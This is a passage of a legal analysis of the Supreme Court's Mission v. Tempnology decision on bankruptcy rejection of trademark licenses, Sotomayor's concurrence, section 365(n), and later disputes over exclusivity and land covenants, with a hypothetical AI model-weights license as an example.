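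The objection probably would not have changed the result for Mission. As Spinelli explained at the argument, a licensor that wants to stop a licensee outside bankruptcy has to sue for infringement, and the license is a complete defense. The licensee can raise that defense without the licensor's cooperation. But Mann's point shows that it is harder to separate what a debtor has given from what it still owes when nothing physical has changed hands.

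The rule about the estate's property also has a limit that Kagan did not dwell on. Outside bankruptcy, a company that breaks a contract owes full damages, and a court may even order it to perform. Rejection generally lets the debtor avoid that order and pay only a fraction of the damages. To that extent, bankruptcy does give the debtor something new, and Tempnology could quote *Bildisco* for the idea that a debtor may treat its contracts in ways it "could not have employed absent the bankruptcy filing". The 1924 rule therefore can't mean that bankruptcy leaves a debtor's contracts unchanged. It can only restrict what the estate takes back, which was enough to decide the question in *Mission*.

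### Avoidance without its limits

Kagan's other structural argument was that Tempnology's reading would let debtors get around the rules on avoidance. Those rules are in sections 544 to 553 of the Code, separate from section 365. They cover fraudulent transfers and payments that favor one creditor over the others shortly before the filing.

Congress deliberately made these provisions hard to use. The estate can recover even a fraudulent transfer only if it took place within a set period before the bankruptcy, and to do so the estate has to bring what one appeals court called a "full-blown federal lawsuit". A judge usually decides a request to reject a contract in a much quicker proceeding and defers to the debtor's business judgment. The Department of Justice observed that a debtor could pass that test whenever a new license would bring in more than the payments still due from the existing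 licensee. If rejection also canceled the license, few debtors would use the harder provisions.

Tempnology called the comparison with avoidance a red herring. It argued that avoidance treats a transfer as though it had never happened, whereas rejection leaves the counterparty with a claim for damages. Mission Product Holdings replied that someone who loses property through avoidance also gets at least a claim. A person who received a fraudulent transfer in good faith gets a lien on the property for whatever they paid. On Tempnology's reading, an honest licensee who had paid a fair price would have only an unsecured claim, which is worse than a lien. This is perhaps the most damaging argument in either side's briefs, and it is odd that Kagan left it out.

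In *A Functional Analysis of Executory Contracts* (*Minnesota Law Review*, 1989), Jay Westbrook criticized the Fourth Circuit's *Lubrizol* decision for turning rejection into a kind of avoidance. In the passage that Mission Product Holdings quotes, he called this "so dangerous" because the new power did not require insolvency and had no time limit. Kagan's argument about avoidance is much the same as his, though she cited Andrew and not Westbrook.

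The power would also have been arbitrary, because a debtor can reject only executory contracts, and whether a contract is executory can depend on minor remaining duties. Lubrizol lost the metal-coating technology partly because it still had to deliver quarterly sales reports and keep its accounts open to inspection, which led the Fourth Circuit to find the license executory. In the AI developer example, the company could take back the model's weights because the trustee still had interviews to conduct.

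### The inference from the special rules

Tempnology mainly argued that the special rules in section 365 would seem unnecessary if every counterparty kept its rights anyway, an argument that had also supported the Fourth Circuit's reading. Besides section 365(n), Tempnology pointed to section 365(h), which lets a tenant stay when a bankrupt landlord rejects the lease, and section 365(i), which does something similar for certain buyers of land.

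This is a fair argument, and the statute's text and history gave it some support. When Congress enacted the Bankruptcy Code in 1978, it began section 365(g) with the words "except as provided in" and then listed parts of subsections (h) and (i). The protected counterparties can also choose between keeping certain rights and treating the contract as "terminated", and Tempnology inferred that rejection terminates the contract for everyone else. After *Lubrizol*, Congress left section 365(g) alone and added a new provision for certain licensees, which might suggest that it accepted the Fourth Circuit's general rule and only wanted an exception.

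Mission Product Holdings answered that the words "except as provided" in section 365(g) introduce exceptions to the rule that a breach leads to a damages claim, and do not imply that other counterparties lose their rights. A tenant who stays may subtract its losses from the rent but cannot also claim damages from the estate. Section 365(g) lists the subsections that restrict damages in this way, not the ones that let a tenant or buyer stay. As for the word "terminated", the statute lets the counterparty, not the debtor, choose termination, just as contract law does after a serious breach.

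Kagan concentrated on how the special rules came about. Tempnology had described them as a careful scheme of exceptions, but Congress wrote them over half a century, usually in response to a particular problem. Mission's reply brief gives much of the history:

| Year | Whom Congress protected | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | Tenants of a bankrupt landlord | Conflicting decisions on whether they could stay |
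| 1978 | Buyers already in possession of land they had contracted to buy | Decisions that took away their interest in the land |
| 1984 | Buyers of timeshares | Courts that refused to recognize their rights |
| 1988 | Licensees of patents and some other intellectual property | The *Lubrizol* decision |
| 1994 | Tenants again, for rights such as subletting | Decisions that ended those rights on rejection |

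The 1988 law was the closest to Mission's case. The Senate report on it said that Congress had never meant section 365 to be "a mechanism for stripping innocent licensee[s] of rights", and that the bill corrected some courts that had read it that way. Congress did not rewrite the whole section. The House report said that a "comprehensive re-working" might be the best solution in the long run, but that *Lubrizol* was discouraging companies from licensing technology and the problem had to be solved immediately.

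Kagan drew two conclusions from this history. The more cautious one was that such a "mash-up of legislative interventions" reveals very little about section 365(g). Congress did not approve *Lubrizol* for everything else by overruling it for patents. Her bolder conclusion, which she took from Andrew's review of the record, was that Congress "whacked Tempnology's view of rejection wherever it raised its head", meaning that each time Congress met the consequences of the idea that rejection ends all contractual rights, it disapproved.

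Mann called this a "whack-a-mole" theory of legislation and suggested that future courts should take notice of it. The bolder conclusion has two problems. A legislature that dislikes a rule's effect on tenants, land buyers and patent licensees might still approve of its effect on other people. And what a committee thought in 1988 is weak evidence of what Congress meant when it enacted the Code ten years earlier. But Kagan didn't need the bolder conclusion. Tempnology was asking the Court to read "breach" as nearly its opposite, which required a strong inference from the special rules. The history makes that inference weak, even if it doesn't reverse it.

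Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had suggested something close to this at oral argument. She asked whether one could say that Congress had taken no position on *Lubrizol* for trademarks, and Spinelli replied, "One could say that," according to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript.

Courts try not to read one part of a statute in a way that makes another part pointless. Kagan replied in a footnote that treating rejection as a breach still leaves the special rules with a purpose, because they add to or adjust the general rule. They give details about what happens after rejection, which the law otherwise leaves mostly to the states.

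Some of these adjustments leave the protected counterparty worse off than the general rule would. A patent licensee, for example, must pay its royalties without deducting its losses. Tempnology found it absurd that an "exception" would offer less than the rule. Justice Sotomayor called a similar result "counterintuitive" at the argument, although she later joined Kagan's opinion and discussed the difference in her concurrence. Mission Product Holdings answered that patent licensees can't choose the better rule, because a specific provision overrides a general one. That answer explains how the two rules fit together legally, but not why Congress would want trademark licensees to do better. The most likely explanation is that Congress never compared the two kinds of licensee.

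Tempnology also mentioned a bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2013 but the Senate did not adopt. It would have added trademarks to the protected kinds of intellectual property. Kagan ignored this argument, which is weak. Bills fail for many reasons, and this one would also have required the bankruptcy trustee to keep monitoring the quality of licensed products. A senator could have opposed that requirement without thinking that rejection cancels licenses.

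### The burden of policing a trademark

The First Circuit's strongest point was that a trademark owner must check the quality of its licensees' goods or risk losing the mark. This worried several justices at the argument. Justice Samuel Alito raised it first, asking how the debtor could stop performing its duties without putting the trademark at risk. Sotomayor compared the license to something lent on condition that the lender approves of how the borrower uses it. Kagan asked whether quality control took trademarks outside "normal contract law". Spinelli answered that it did not, and that the duty to police quality comes from trademark law, with or without a contract.

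The Supreme Court accepted that the burden was real but gave two reasons why that burden could not decide the case. The first was that the quality-control argument applied only to trademarks, whereas Tempnology's reading of section 365 applied to nearly every executory contract. The Court said that adopting this reading because of quality control would "allow the tail to wag the Doberman", since nothing in the section creates a separate rule for trademarks.

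The other reason was that rejection frees a debtor only from its contractual duties, not from the burdens that the law places on anyone who owns property. A bankrupt landlord can reject its promise to pay the tenants' cable bill, but it still has to obey the fire code. Tempnology could likewise drop any promise it had made to Mission about reviewing products, but it would have to decide whether the Coolcore name was worth the cost of maintaining, as with any other asset. If it neglected the name, the license might lose value too, but Mission could decide whether the name was still worth using.

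Treating rejection as a breach can still burden the debtor. Tempnology warned that a struggling franchise business might need to change its brand to survive, and that old licenses could prevent it. It also thought the rule was unfair to ordinary creditors, who might have put large sums into the company and would recover only a small fraction of what they were owed while a licensee kept its full rights. It suggested that licensees could protect themselves in advance by asking for collateral or by having a separate company own the trademark.

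The government's brief described the harm Tempnology's rule could do. In its example, someone opens a branch of a restaurant chain called BurgerTown and pays for signs, uniforms, menus and approved kitchen equipment. If rejection canceled the license, the chain's owner could file for bankruptcy because of trouble elsewhere in its business, then make the franchisee pay for a second license. People would also be less willing to buy a license from any company that looked financially weak. Mission Product Holdings noted that every association of trademark owners and professionals that filed a brief in the case opposed Tempnology's rule. Presumably their members cared more about being able to sell reliable licenses than about being able to escape from them.

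Mission argued that letting a licensee keep its rights is fair to other creditors because a licensee is not in the same position as a lender. Outside bankruptcy, the lender could not have seized the licensee's rights to pay off the debtor's loan, so it loses nothing when bankruptcy leaves those rights intact. This argument is convincing for the license itself, but it does not apply to the services that the debtor has stopped providing. The licensee has to wait with the other creditors to be compensated for those.

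Kagan admitted that her rule "may indeed impede some reorganizations". But the Bankruptcy Code does not permit everything that would help a debtor recover, and Congress also had to consider what counterparties could legitimately expect. Section 365 already lets debtors escape their future obligations and pay very little for doing so. Mission had argued more bluntly that if helping the debtor were reason enough, the estate could cancel anybody's rights in its property.

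### The holding and its reach

The Court held that rejecting an executory contract "has the same effect as a breach outside bankruptcy" and cannot rescind rights that the contract previously granted. Tempnology's rejection therefore did not revoke Mission's trademark license. The decision did not cover Mission's exclusive distribution rights, because the First Circuit had found that Mission raised its argument about them too late. Justice Neil Gorsuch, the only dissenter, doubted that the companies still had a live dispute and would have dismissed the case, so no justice defended the view that rejection works like rescission.

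The rule extends well beyond trademarks. Kagan wrote that rejection of "any contract" operates as a breach, and nothing in the text of section 365(g) distinguishes one industry or subject from another. Special rules written by Congress, such as those for tenants, patent licensees and union contracts, still apply. Otherwise the same principle governs a photocopier lease, a restaurant franchise and a license to run an AI model. Mann expected *Mission* to be one of the Court's most important bankruptcy decisions of the decade because it dealt with a basic question about a bankrupt company's contracts.

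But Kagan said the counterparty keeps its rights assuming "no special contract term or state law" would change the result, a condition she applied to both the photocopier example and licenses. The Court held that a counterparty keeps the rights it would have kept after an ordinary breach, which is narrower than a federal right to keep whatever the contract granted. If the lease had allowed the dealer to collect the copier whenever the servicing stopped, the law firm might have lost the machine with or without a bankruptcy. Kagan did not discuss which terms or state laws would have that effect.

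## Justice Sotomayor's concurrence: contract terms and state law decide what survives

Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined Kagan's opinion in full but wrote a short concurrence to highlight two of its consequences. First, a right survives rejection only if it would have survived an ordinary breach, which depends on the contract and on nonbankruptcy law. Second, trademark licensees can now be better off than patent licensees. No other justice joined her, and a concurrence does not bind lower courts. But her first point only spells out a condition already in Kagan's rule, so a court would have little reason to ignore it.

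### No automatic right to continue

Justice Sotomayor wrote in her concurrence that not every trademark licensee has an "unfettered right" to keep using a mark. A licensee whose right would have ended with an ordinary breach also loses it when a bankrupt licensor rejects the contract.

For examples, she cited six pages of a brief by the American Intellectual Property Law Association (2018), whose members represent both owners and users of intellectual property. The association supported neither company and took no position on whether Mission's license survived. It thought the First Circuit was wrong to hold that rejection ends every trademark license, but it warned against assuming that licenses always survive. The cases in its brief are all older than *Mission*, and most arose outside bankruptcy, but they are still useful because Sotomayor's test depends on what would have happened outside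 bankruptcy.

Sotomayor did not set out a procedure, but her concurrence and the brief together suggest four questions to ask about any right after a rejection:

1. What exactly did the contract grant?
2. Does the contract end or limit the right when the debtor stops performing?
3. Does state law, or federal law outside the Bankruptcy Code, end or limit it?
4. Has the counterparty kept its own promises?

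### Reading the contract

One contract can grant several rights that last for different periods. Mission's trademark license was due to expire in July 2016, while its patent license was perpetual. A right's survival also depends on whether the contract granted it at signing or only promised to grant it later. The law firm Cooley's *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor's Bankruptcy* (2009) warns that a promise of a future license will probably be unenforceable once the licensor is bankrupt, even if the license was supposed to take effect when the licensor filed for bankruptcy.

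Some terms leave the license in place but make it useless. The American Intellectual Property Law Association's brief gives the example of a licensee that must send the licensor a prototype before manufacturing anything, under a contract that treats the prototype as rejected if the licensor doesn't reply within a set period. A bankrupt licensor that has stopped performing has little reason to reply, so the licensee can't make the product and has only a claim for damages. The licensee might argue that a party shouldn't benefit from the failure of a condition if it caused that failure, a principle that contract law often recognizes. The brief doesn't discuss this argument, which would probably be weaker where the contract states what silence means.

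The Coolcore agreement was less risky for Mission because Tempnology had approved some uses of its marks in advance. Mission could have continued those uses without further approval, though it might have had trouble with a new design.

The association's other example is a license to make a bottled drink from the licensor's secret syrup. The contract states how much syrup the licensee must buy and how much to dilute it, but doesn't mention quality. If the licensor stops making the syrup, the licensee can't use a different one and keep the brand name on the bottle, because the original syrup guarantees the drink's quality. The licensee would therefore have nothing to sell under the license, even though the license survives.

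A contract can also end the license outright. The association thought parties could draft a license that ends if the licensor breaches, as long as the clause doesn't depend on the bankruptcy itself. Section 365(e) of the Bankruptcy Code overrides clauses that change rights solely because of a party's insolvency, its bankruptcy filing or the appointment of a trustee. Its wording isn't limited to clauses that hurt the debtor, so a clause that canceled the license when the licensor filed for bankruptcy would probably fail. A clause that canceled it when the licensor stopped providing support might work.

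Such a clause would also apply outside bankruptcy, so the licensor could end the license whenever it liked by failing to meet its obligations. A licensee with a good lawyer would probably refuse to sign. The greater danger may be a clause that has this effect by accident. In the AI developer example, the contract might let the trustee run the model "for as long as the developer hosts it". The drafter may have meant only to describe the arrangement, but a court could conclude that the license ends when the hosting does.

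### What other law adds

Many licenses are vague or incomplete, and some trademark licenses are unwritten. Courts fill the gaps, sometimes in ways that restrict the licensee. In 2010 a federal court in North Carolina found no evidence of a written license but still ordered the licensee to comply with the bankrupt licensor's quality control. In 1996 the Second Circuit stopped a company from selling stale goods under a trademark, even though its contract didn't expressly forbid this.

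Trademark law also protects the public. Just after the pages that Sotomayor cited, the association describes cases in which courts weighed harm to the public, such as confusion about who made a product, against the policy of holding parties to their agreements. If the harm is greater, a court can change or end the agreement. A bankrupt licensor could try to escape a license this way, but it would have to show that the license hurts the public, and it might have to bring a separate lawsuit within the bankruptcy case. This would be much harder than rejecting the license, and it would be of little use to a debtor whose contract doesn't involve trademarks.

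State law decides ordinary contract questions, such as how serious a breach must be before the other side can end the contract, and whether a party may subtract its losses from what it owes. The Supreme Court didn't replace these rules with national ones. Two licensees with identical contracts could therefore have different rights if different states' laws govern their contracts.

### Keeping up the counterparty's side

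A counterparty that wants to keep its rights has to keep performing. The association relied on a 1992 Third Circuit decision involving the oil-change chain Jiffy Lube. The court held that the injured side may not "stop performance and continue to take advantage of the contract's benefits".

If a trademark licensee ignores the licensor's standards, its goods are no longer licensed, and selling them under the mark is infringement. In a 1986 Second Circuit case about leather goods, the goods lacked a certificate of inspection. In the AI developer example, if the trustee skipped the yearly interviews because the developer had stopped hosting the model, the developer, or whoever bought its assets, could have a reason to end the license.

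An unpaid license fee can lead to litigation over the licensee's rights, even if the licensee disputes that the money is due. Bankruptcy Judge Sontchi's opinion in *In re Kemeta, LLC* describes a dispute over technology for detecting medical conditions from a person's breath. Invoy Technologies had agreed to pay Kemeta a $250,000 license fee. It paid the first six installments, totaling $120,000, but not the last $130,000. After Kemeta's bankruptcy trustee rejected the license, Invoy asked to keep its rights under section 365(n). The trustee and one of Kemeta's lenders objected, arguing mainly that a breach before the bankruptcy filing meant the contract was no longer executory. Invoy disputed that the last payment was due, because the contract made it conditional on Kemeta meeting its own obligations. The court held a two-day hearing in March 2012 to take evidence on the dispute.

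Mission's case raised few of these difficulties because of Tempnology's concession about its own breach, so the Court could state the general rule without examining the details of the contract or any state's law.

### Why a patent licensee may pay more

Sotomayor's second point was that trademark licensees have rights after rejection that are "more expansive in some respects" than those of other licensees. The difference comes from section 365(n), which applies only to "intellectual property" as the Code defines it, now in section 101(35A). The original list, in the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 100-506* (1988), has six entries:

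- trade secrets
- inventions, processes, designs and plants protected by patent law
- patent applications
- plant varieties
- works protected by copyright
- mask works, which are the layouts of semiconductor chips

The property counts only to the extent that nonbankruptcy law protects it. If the debtor rejects a license to such property, the licensee can keep its rights, or it can treat the contract as terminated if the breach is serious enough to allow that. A licensee that keeps its rights must make every royalty payment and gives up any right to subtract what the debtor owes it (setoff). It also gives up any claim under the contract to be paid ahead of older debts as an expense of running the estate.

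Suppose a licensee owes $100,000 a year and loses $30,000 a year because the licensor has stopped providing technical support. Suppose also that unsecured creditors receive 5 cents on the dollar.

- Under section 365(n), the licensee pays the full $100,000. It has at most a $30,000 claim for that year's loss, worth $30,000 × 0.05 = $1,500, so the license costs it $98,500.
- Under the general rule, if state law allows the deduction, it pays $100,000 − $30,000 = $70,000.

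The trademark licensee is $28,500 better off. Both have lost the same support, but a deduction recovers the full value of that loss, while a claim against the estate recovers only 5 percent. With the same figures, a tenant of a bankrupt landlord would also pay $70,000 under section 365(h).

The trademark licensee loses this advantage if the contract or state law does not allow deductions. It then pays $100,000 and files a claim, like the patent licensee. A licensee that deducts $30,000 without a right to has underpaid, and the licensor may end the license on that ground. When the license is worth much more than the deduction, it may be safer to pay in full or ask the court before deducting.

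Patent licensees can't easily avoid the full payment by calling it something other than a royalty. FindLaw's *Bankruptcy Code Section 365(n) Protects Licensees Right to Continued Use* describes a 1994 Ninth Circuit decision, *In re Prize Frize*, which held that a fixed license fee was a royalty because the licensee paid it for the use of intellectual property. But courts have let licensees subtract some advances from later payments. Licensees can also owe royalties after the debtor sells the technology. In a Third Circuit case, Judge Nygaard described a licensee that still owed the original royalties after the debtor, CellNet Data Systems, had sold the intellectual property to another company and rejected the license.

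Section 365(n) also has advantages that the general rule lacks:

| | General rule, including trademarks | Section 365(n) |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for keeping the license | The contract and nonbankruptcy law | The licensee's choice under the Bankruptcy Code |
| Losses from missing support | Deducted from payments if the contract and nonbankruptcy law allow it, otherwise a damages claim | A damages claim |
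| Exclusive right to the licensed property | Depends on nonbankruptcy law | The licensee can enforce it |
| A copy that the contract promised but the debtor never delivered | Usually only a damages claim | The estate must deliver it if it has one and the licensee asks in writing |
| The wait before the debtor assumes or rejects | No special protection for licensees | On written request, the estate must perform the contract or hand over the property, as far as the contract provides |

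Congress deliberately protected exclusive rights. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.Rep. No. 100-1012* (1988) explains that an amendment to the bill clarified that a licensor must honor an exclusive license even after rejecting the contract. Mission tried and failed to use this provision for its exclusive right to sell towels.

Sotomayor did not think these differences affected the meaning of rejection in section 365(g). She cited the Senate report on the 1988 law, which stated that the bill did not "intend any inference to be drawn" about other executory contracts.

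Section 365(n) looks like the better rule for a licensee that pays no royalties. The trustee in the AI developer example pays nothing for the license, so it has no payments from which to deduct its losses. It would give up very little by relying on section 365(n), and it might gain the right to a copy of the model.

### Getting a copy of the property

Permission to use software is worth little without a copy of it. The chairman of the Senate's patents subcommittee urged colleagues to support the bill because a licensee can get the intellectual property only from its owner (Congressional Record, 1987). A licensee can't get a company's secret process or unpublished code from another supplier, the way a restaurant can with tables. The same is true of model weights that a developer has never released.

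Section 365(n) therefore protects the licensee's right to an "embodiment" of the property as well as the right to use it. The law firm Skadden (2010) reports that the Senate committee meant tangible objects that record the property, such as books, blueprints and electronic media. The First Circuit's examples from the committee's report included a computer program's source code. A file of model weights on a disk seems to fit that description, if the law protects its contents as a trade secret or another listed kind of property.

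But the section does not give every licensee a copy. As Cooley points out, the estate has to deliver one only if the license, or a supplementary agreement, provides for it. The licensee's rights are also limited to those that existed immediately before the bankruptcy case began. Consider three versions of the AI developer's contract, all signed before the filing and all including a license to run the model:

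- The developer gives the trustee a copy of the weights at signing. The trustee already has what it needs and doesn't have to ask the estate for anything.
- The developer promises to deliver a copy whenever the trustee asks, but the trustee hasn't yet asked. If section 365(n) applies, the trustee can demand the copy in writing. Under the general rule, rejection would probably leave it with a claim for damages, because the developer still had to deliver the file.
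- The developer promises only to let the trustee use the model on the developer's own servers. The trustee can't demand a copy even under section 365(n), because the contract never gave it a right to one.

If the developer trained an improved version after filing for bankruptcy, section 365(n) would probably give the trustee no right to it, even if the contract promised future improvements. The contract should name the version that exists on the filing date.

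The comparison with source code is helpful but inexact. Raymond's *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers* compares a finished program to a restaurant meal and its source code to the recipe. A customer with only the finished program can use it but can't easily repair or rebuild it. Model weights are partly like the meal because they are what runs. A trustee who wanted to retrain the model might also need the training code and data, and even running it would require software that can load the weights. A trustee whose contract mentions only "the weights" might therefore receive less than expected.

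Software customers often manage this risk through escrow, in which a neutral company holds the source code and releases it if the developer fails to meet its obligations. Raymond quotes lawyers who advised against making the bankruptcy filing the trigger for release, since section 365(e) would invalidate such a clause. They recommended a trigger based on the practical problem, such as a failure to maintain the software. For an AI model, the trigger might be thirty days without hosting.

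Before 1988, lawyers also worried that if the code in escrow belonged to the estate, the automatic stay could prevent the customer from collecting it. Section 365(n) now gives the customer a strong argument against this. Once the customer makes a written request, the estate may not interfere with the customer's contractual right to get the property from someone else, including an escrow company. This applies before rejection, and also afterward if the customer keeps its rights.

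### What Congress could change

Sotomayor thought that if trademark licensees should have different rights, Congress could write a provision for them, as it had for other groups. Congress has not added one to section 365. The U.S. Code lists only one set of changes to the section since the decision, from December 2020, which dealt with commercial rent during the pandemic and did not change section 365(n).

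The National Bankruptcy Conference's *NBC Report on S 1720 Patent Transparency and Improvement Act of 2013* (2014) discusses the Senate counterpart to the House's 2013 proposal to bring trademarks under section 365(n). Before *Mission*, a trademark licensee in the First or Fourth Circuit would have had good reason to support that change. Now it might not, because section 365(n) would also take away its right to deduct losses. In the example above, that would cost it $28,500 a year.

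## Telling a right already granted from performance still owed

To apply *Mission*, a court must distinguish the rights a debtor has already granted from the performance it still owes. This was fairly easy for Mission's trademark license but is much harder for its exclusive right to sell Tempnology's towels and hoodies, and the Supreme Court did not attempt it for the exclusive right. In a footnote, the Court found "no reason to doubt" that Mission had waived its argument about exclusivity, according to *US Supreme Court Upholds State Law Rights of Trademark Licensees* (2019) by Ropes & Gray, which represented Tempnology. Mission had argued that Tempnology could no longer object on the ground of waiver because it had not done so when it opposed Supreme Court review.

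The exclusive rights were probably worth more than the trademark license. When Mission complained that its patent license had little value without exclusivity, Kayatta replied that most of the contract's value apparently came from the exclusive distribution rights. In his dissent, Gorsuch thought it "far from clear" that Mission could recover any money for losing a nonexclusive right to use a logo.

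Whether a right survives rejection can make a large difference to how much its holder collects. Suppose Tempnology sold towels to other stores during the ten months left on Mission's contract, and this cost Mission $200,000. If rejection ended the exclusivity, Mission would have a prepetition claim, worth $10,000 at 5 cents on the dollar. If the exclusivity survived, the estate would have violated Mission's rights after the bankruptcy filing. Mission argued that such losses are an expense of the bankruptcy case, which ranks ahead of the older debts. On that view, Mission could collect the full $200,000 if the estate had enough money.

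### Mission's argument for exclusivity

Kayatta had feared that if trademark licenses survived rejection, exclusive distribution rights would too, and perhaps even a right to advance notice before the debtor stops performing. Mission argued in its briefs that exclusive distribution rights should survive.

A patent owner can stop everyone else from making, using or selling the invention, and can grant parts of that right separately, often by product and territory. Mission said Tempnology had given it the right to sell certain products in the United States and to keep everyone else, including Tempnology, from selling them there. Anyone who buys a patent takes it subject to the licenses already granted, so a buyer of Tempnology's patents would have had to respect Mission's exclusivity. Mission argued that the bankruptcy estate can't be in a better position than that buyer.

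Tempnology answered that Mission had only a contractual right to distribute goods. Mission cited a 1927 Supreme Court decision that any language by which a patent owner consents to someone else selling the invention is a license. This answers only half of the objection, because Tempnology's consent to Mission's sales may well have been a license, but its promise not to sell to anybody else was a separate commitment. The First Circuit had noted that the exclusivity "would apply fully even if there were no patent license at all".

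Mission conceded in a footnote to its reply brief that a right to the debtor's future performance turns into a claim for damages. A counterparty keeps its right only if the contract gave it an interest in some separate asset, such as land, a machine or a patent. That line is sensible, but it doesn't settle the dispute over the towels, because a court could describe Tempnology's promise either as a share of its patents or as a promise about its future sales.

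### The Nine Point pipeline dispute

In 2021 two Delaware courts had to decide whether an exclusive right survived rejection. Nine Point Energy produced oil and gas in North Dakota, and Caliber gathered, processed and transported what came out of the wells. Judge Mary Walrath's *Memorandum Opinion in Support of Oral Rulings*, from the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, gives the history. Caliber signed the original contract in 2012 with Nine Point's predecessor, which agreed to pay it a minimum amount every month. The predecessor went bankrupt in 2016 and fought Caliber over the contract. They settled, and an amended contract followed in 2018.

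The contract contained what the industry calls dedications. The law firm Proskauer, which represented the agent for Nine Point's lenders, quotes them in an article on the case. Nine Point dedicated its leases, wells and minerals exclusively to performing the contract and promised not to deliver oil or gas to any company other than Caliber.

Nine Point filed for Chapter 11 on March 15, 2021, and sued Caliber the same day. It wanted to sell its business without the Caliber contract, and the leading bidder would not complete the purchase until the court had ruled on Caliber's rights. Walrath agreed to decide quickly, because other bidders might offer less, or nothing, if they did not know what they were buying.

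Caliber relied on *Mission*, arguing that the contract had transferred a right to it, just as Tempnology had transferred a license. Caliber said Nine Point did not have to produce any oil, but if it did, only Caliber could carry it. Nine Point replied that the dedications were useless to Caliber unless Nine Point kept extracting oil and gas and handing them over, which was the performance it had rejected. If Caliber were right, no debtor could replace a supplier whose contract had an exclusivity clause, so every supplier would ask for one.

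Walrath ruled for Nine Point on May 4. The amended contract stated that the dedications were not executory, but she held that a company cannot sign away in advance its right to reject a contract in bankruptcy. In any case, a debtor must reject a contract as a whole, and the dedications were part of this one. She distinguished *Mission* because a trademark licensee could use the license in its own business, whereas Caliber could use the dedications only to perform services for Nine Point.

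That contrast is less sharp than it looks, because Mission's trademark license also had a limited purpose, which was to let Mission perform its obligations, exercise its rights and promote the aims of the agreement. But those rights included selling goods to its own customers, which Mission could do without Tempnology's help, while Caliber had nothing to carry unless Nine Point sent it something.

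The US District Court for the District of Delaware affirmed on July 30 in *In re Nine Point Energy Holdings, Inc* (2021). Jones Day's *Delaware Court Holds Rejection Eliminates Non-Debtor's Exclusive Right to Provide Services* quotes the main passages. Jones Day represented Nine Point, so both law firms' accounts come from the winning side. The court read *Mission* to protect rights that do not depend on the debtor's future performance. It added in a footnote that exclusivity might seem to belong to Caliber, but "it only has meaning if it is an obligation of" Nine Point. It also accepted Nine Point's warning that a counterparty could otherwise use an exclusivity clause to "inoculate itself from the effects of rejection."

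The decision gives a narrow reason and a broad one. The narrow reason is that Caliber could profit from the dedications only by making Nine Point use its pipelines again. Nine Point could have shut its wells instead, but that is not a realistic choice for an oil producer. The narrow reason seems right, because enforcing the dedications would have restored most of the contract that Nine Point had rejected. The broad reason is that an exclusivity clause is always an obligation of the debtor. But so is every negative covenant, and other courts have enforced many of those after rejection.

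In a later opinion, the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware explained its orders approving the rejection and a sale to an affiliate of the lenders. During the case, Caliber had also sent letters to the companies serving Nine Point in its place, reserving its rights. Walrath found that the letters violated the automatic stay, according to Morgan Lewis' *Delaware Bankruptcy Court Finds Violation of the Automatic Stay* (2021). A counterparty that believes its exclusive right has survived would therefore be wise to ask the bankruptcy court before warning off competitors.

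### Promises attached to land

Caliber also argued that the dedications were covenants running with the land, which are promises that bind later owners of the land as well as the person who made them. That would have made the dedications much stronger, because such a covenant resembles property, and rejection does not return property to the debtor.

North Dakota law requires such a promise to be part of a grant of real property and to benefit the land directly. Walrath held that Caliber's dedications met neither condition. Nine Point had kept its title to the minerals, and oil and gas become personal property once they leave the ground. Caliber could go onto the land to build and maintain its pipelines, but it shared that access with others. Caliber pointed out that a pipeline makes the minerals underneath more valuable, but Walrath thought the promises existed so that Caliber could do its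 job and get paid. The companies had agreed in their settlement to call the dedications covenants running with the land, but this did not change the result, because the classification under state law depends on what a promise does.

Two days after Walrath's ruling, Texas bankruptcy judge Marvin Isgur reached a different result for another oil and gas producer, Sanchez Energy. He let the company reject its contracts but held that they had created valid property covenants under Texas law, which survived rejection, according to Shearman & Sterling's *The Rules of Rejection* (2021). The firm found the analysis sound but wondered how anyone would carry out the covenants without the contracts that supported them. For example, the price and timing of a service might appear only in the rejected contract.

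Isgur had taken a stricter view in *Alta Mesa* (2019), where he held that similar contracts created covenants running with the land under Oklahoma law and that the debtor could not reject them, according to Jackson Walker's *Energy Bankruptcy Alert Judge Isgur Ruling in Alta Mesa*. His approach in *Sanchez* fits better with the Supreme Court's because it separates the debtor's power to reject a contract from the effect of rejection. Another Texas bankruptcy court has since held that debtors can reject contracts containing these covenants, as Clifford Chance's *Navigating the Rejection Maze* (2025) explains.

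Two producers could thus make similar promises to their pipeline companies, and only one of the promises might survive. The same Bankruptcy Code applies to both, so the difference comes from state property law, as one would expect after *Mission*.

### Promises not to compete

Several courts have enforced one kind of negative covenant, the promise not to compete, after rejection. In *Sir Speedy, Inc. v. Morse* (2000), a Massachusetts federal court held that a franchisee still had to honor that promise after validly rejecting the franchise agreement. In *In re Spooner* (2012), an Ohio bankruptcy court accepted that the promise burdened the debtor but wrote that relief "cannot be accomplished by rejecting the Non-Compete Agreement". Proskauer cites similar bankruptcy decisions from Florida in 1995 and Pennsylvania in 1998. All four decisions are older than *Mission*, and none comes from a federal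 appeals court.

These cases rely on the Code's definition of a "claim", which includes a right to payment but includes a right to a court order only if the breach also gives rise to a right to payment. The leading decision is *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), in which the state had ordered a man to clean up a hazardous-waste site. By the time of the bankruptcy, the state wanted money from him, so the Supreme Court treated the order as a claim that bankruptcy could discharge. The Court did not extend this to an order against further pollution. A franchisor can make a similar argument about a former franchisee who opens a rival shop next door. If money would not repair the harm, the franchisor's right to an injunction is not a claim, and bankruptcy does not reduce it to a partial payment.

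The Seventh Circuit accepted an argument of this kind in *In re Udell* (1994), where a carpet company wanted to stop a former employee from competing with it. The court held that the company's right to an injunction was not a claim, because the damages the contract also provided for were not an alternative to the injunction. *Udell* concerned discharge, the release from old debts at the end of a bankruptcy, not rejection.

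The same reasoning may not work for rejection. Easterbrook wrote in the box-fan case that a debtor that has rejected a contract is not subject to an order of specific performance. An injunction enforcing a promise not to compete looks very much like such an order. Kayatta likewise described Mission's undeveloped argument about exclusivity as a demand for specific performance of a negative covenant.

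Michael Andrew's theory that a rejected contract still binds the debtor, though not the estate, offers a partial answer. If the debtor is a person who goes back to work after bankruptcy, it makes some sense that an old promise not to compete still binds them, unless the discharge releases them from it. The theory helps a counterparty less when the debtor is a company that sells everything to a buyer that never made the promise.

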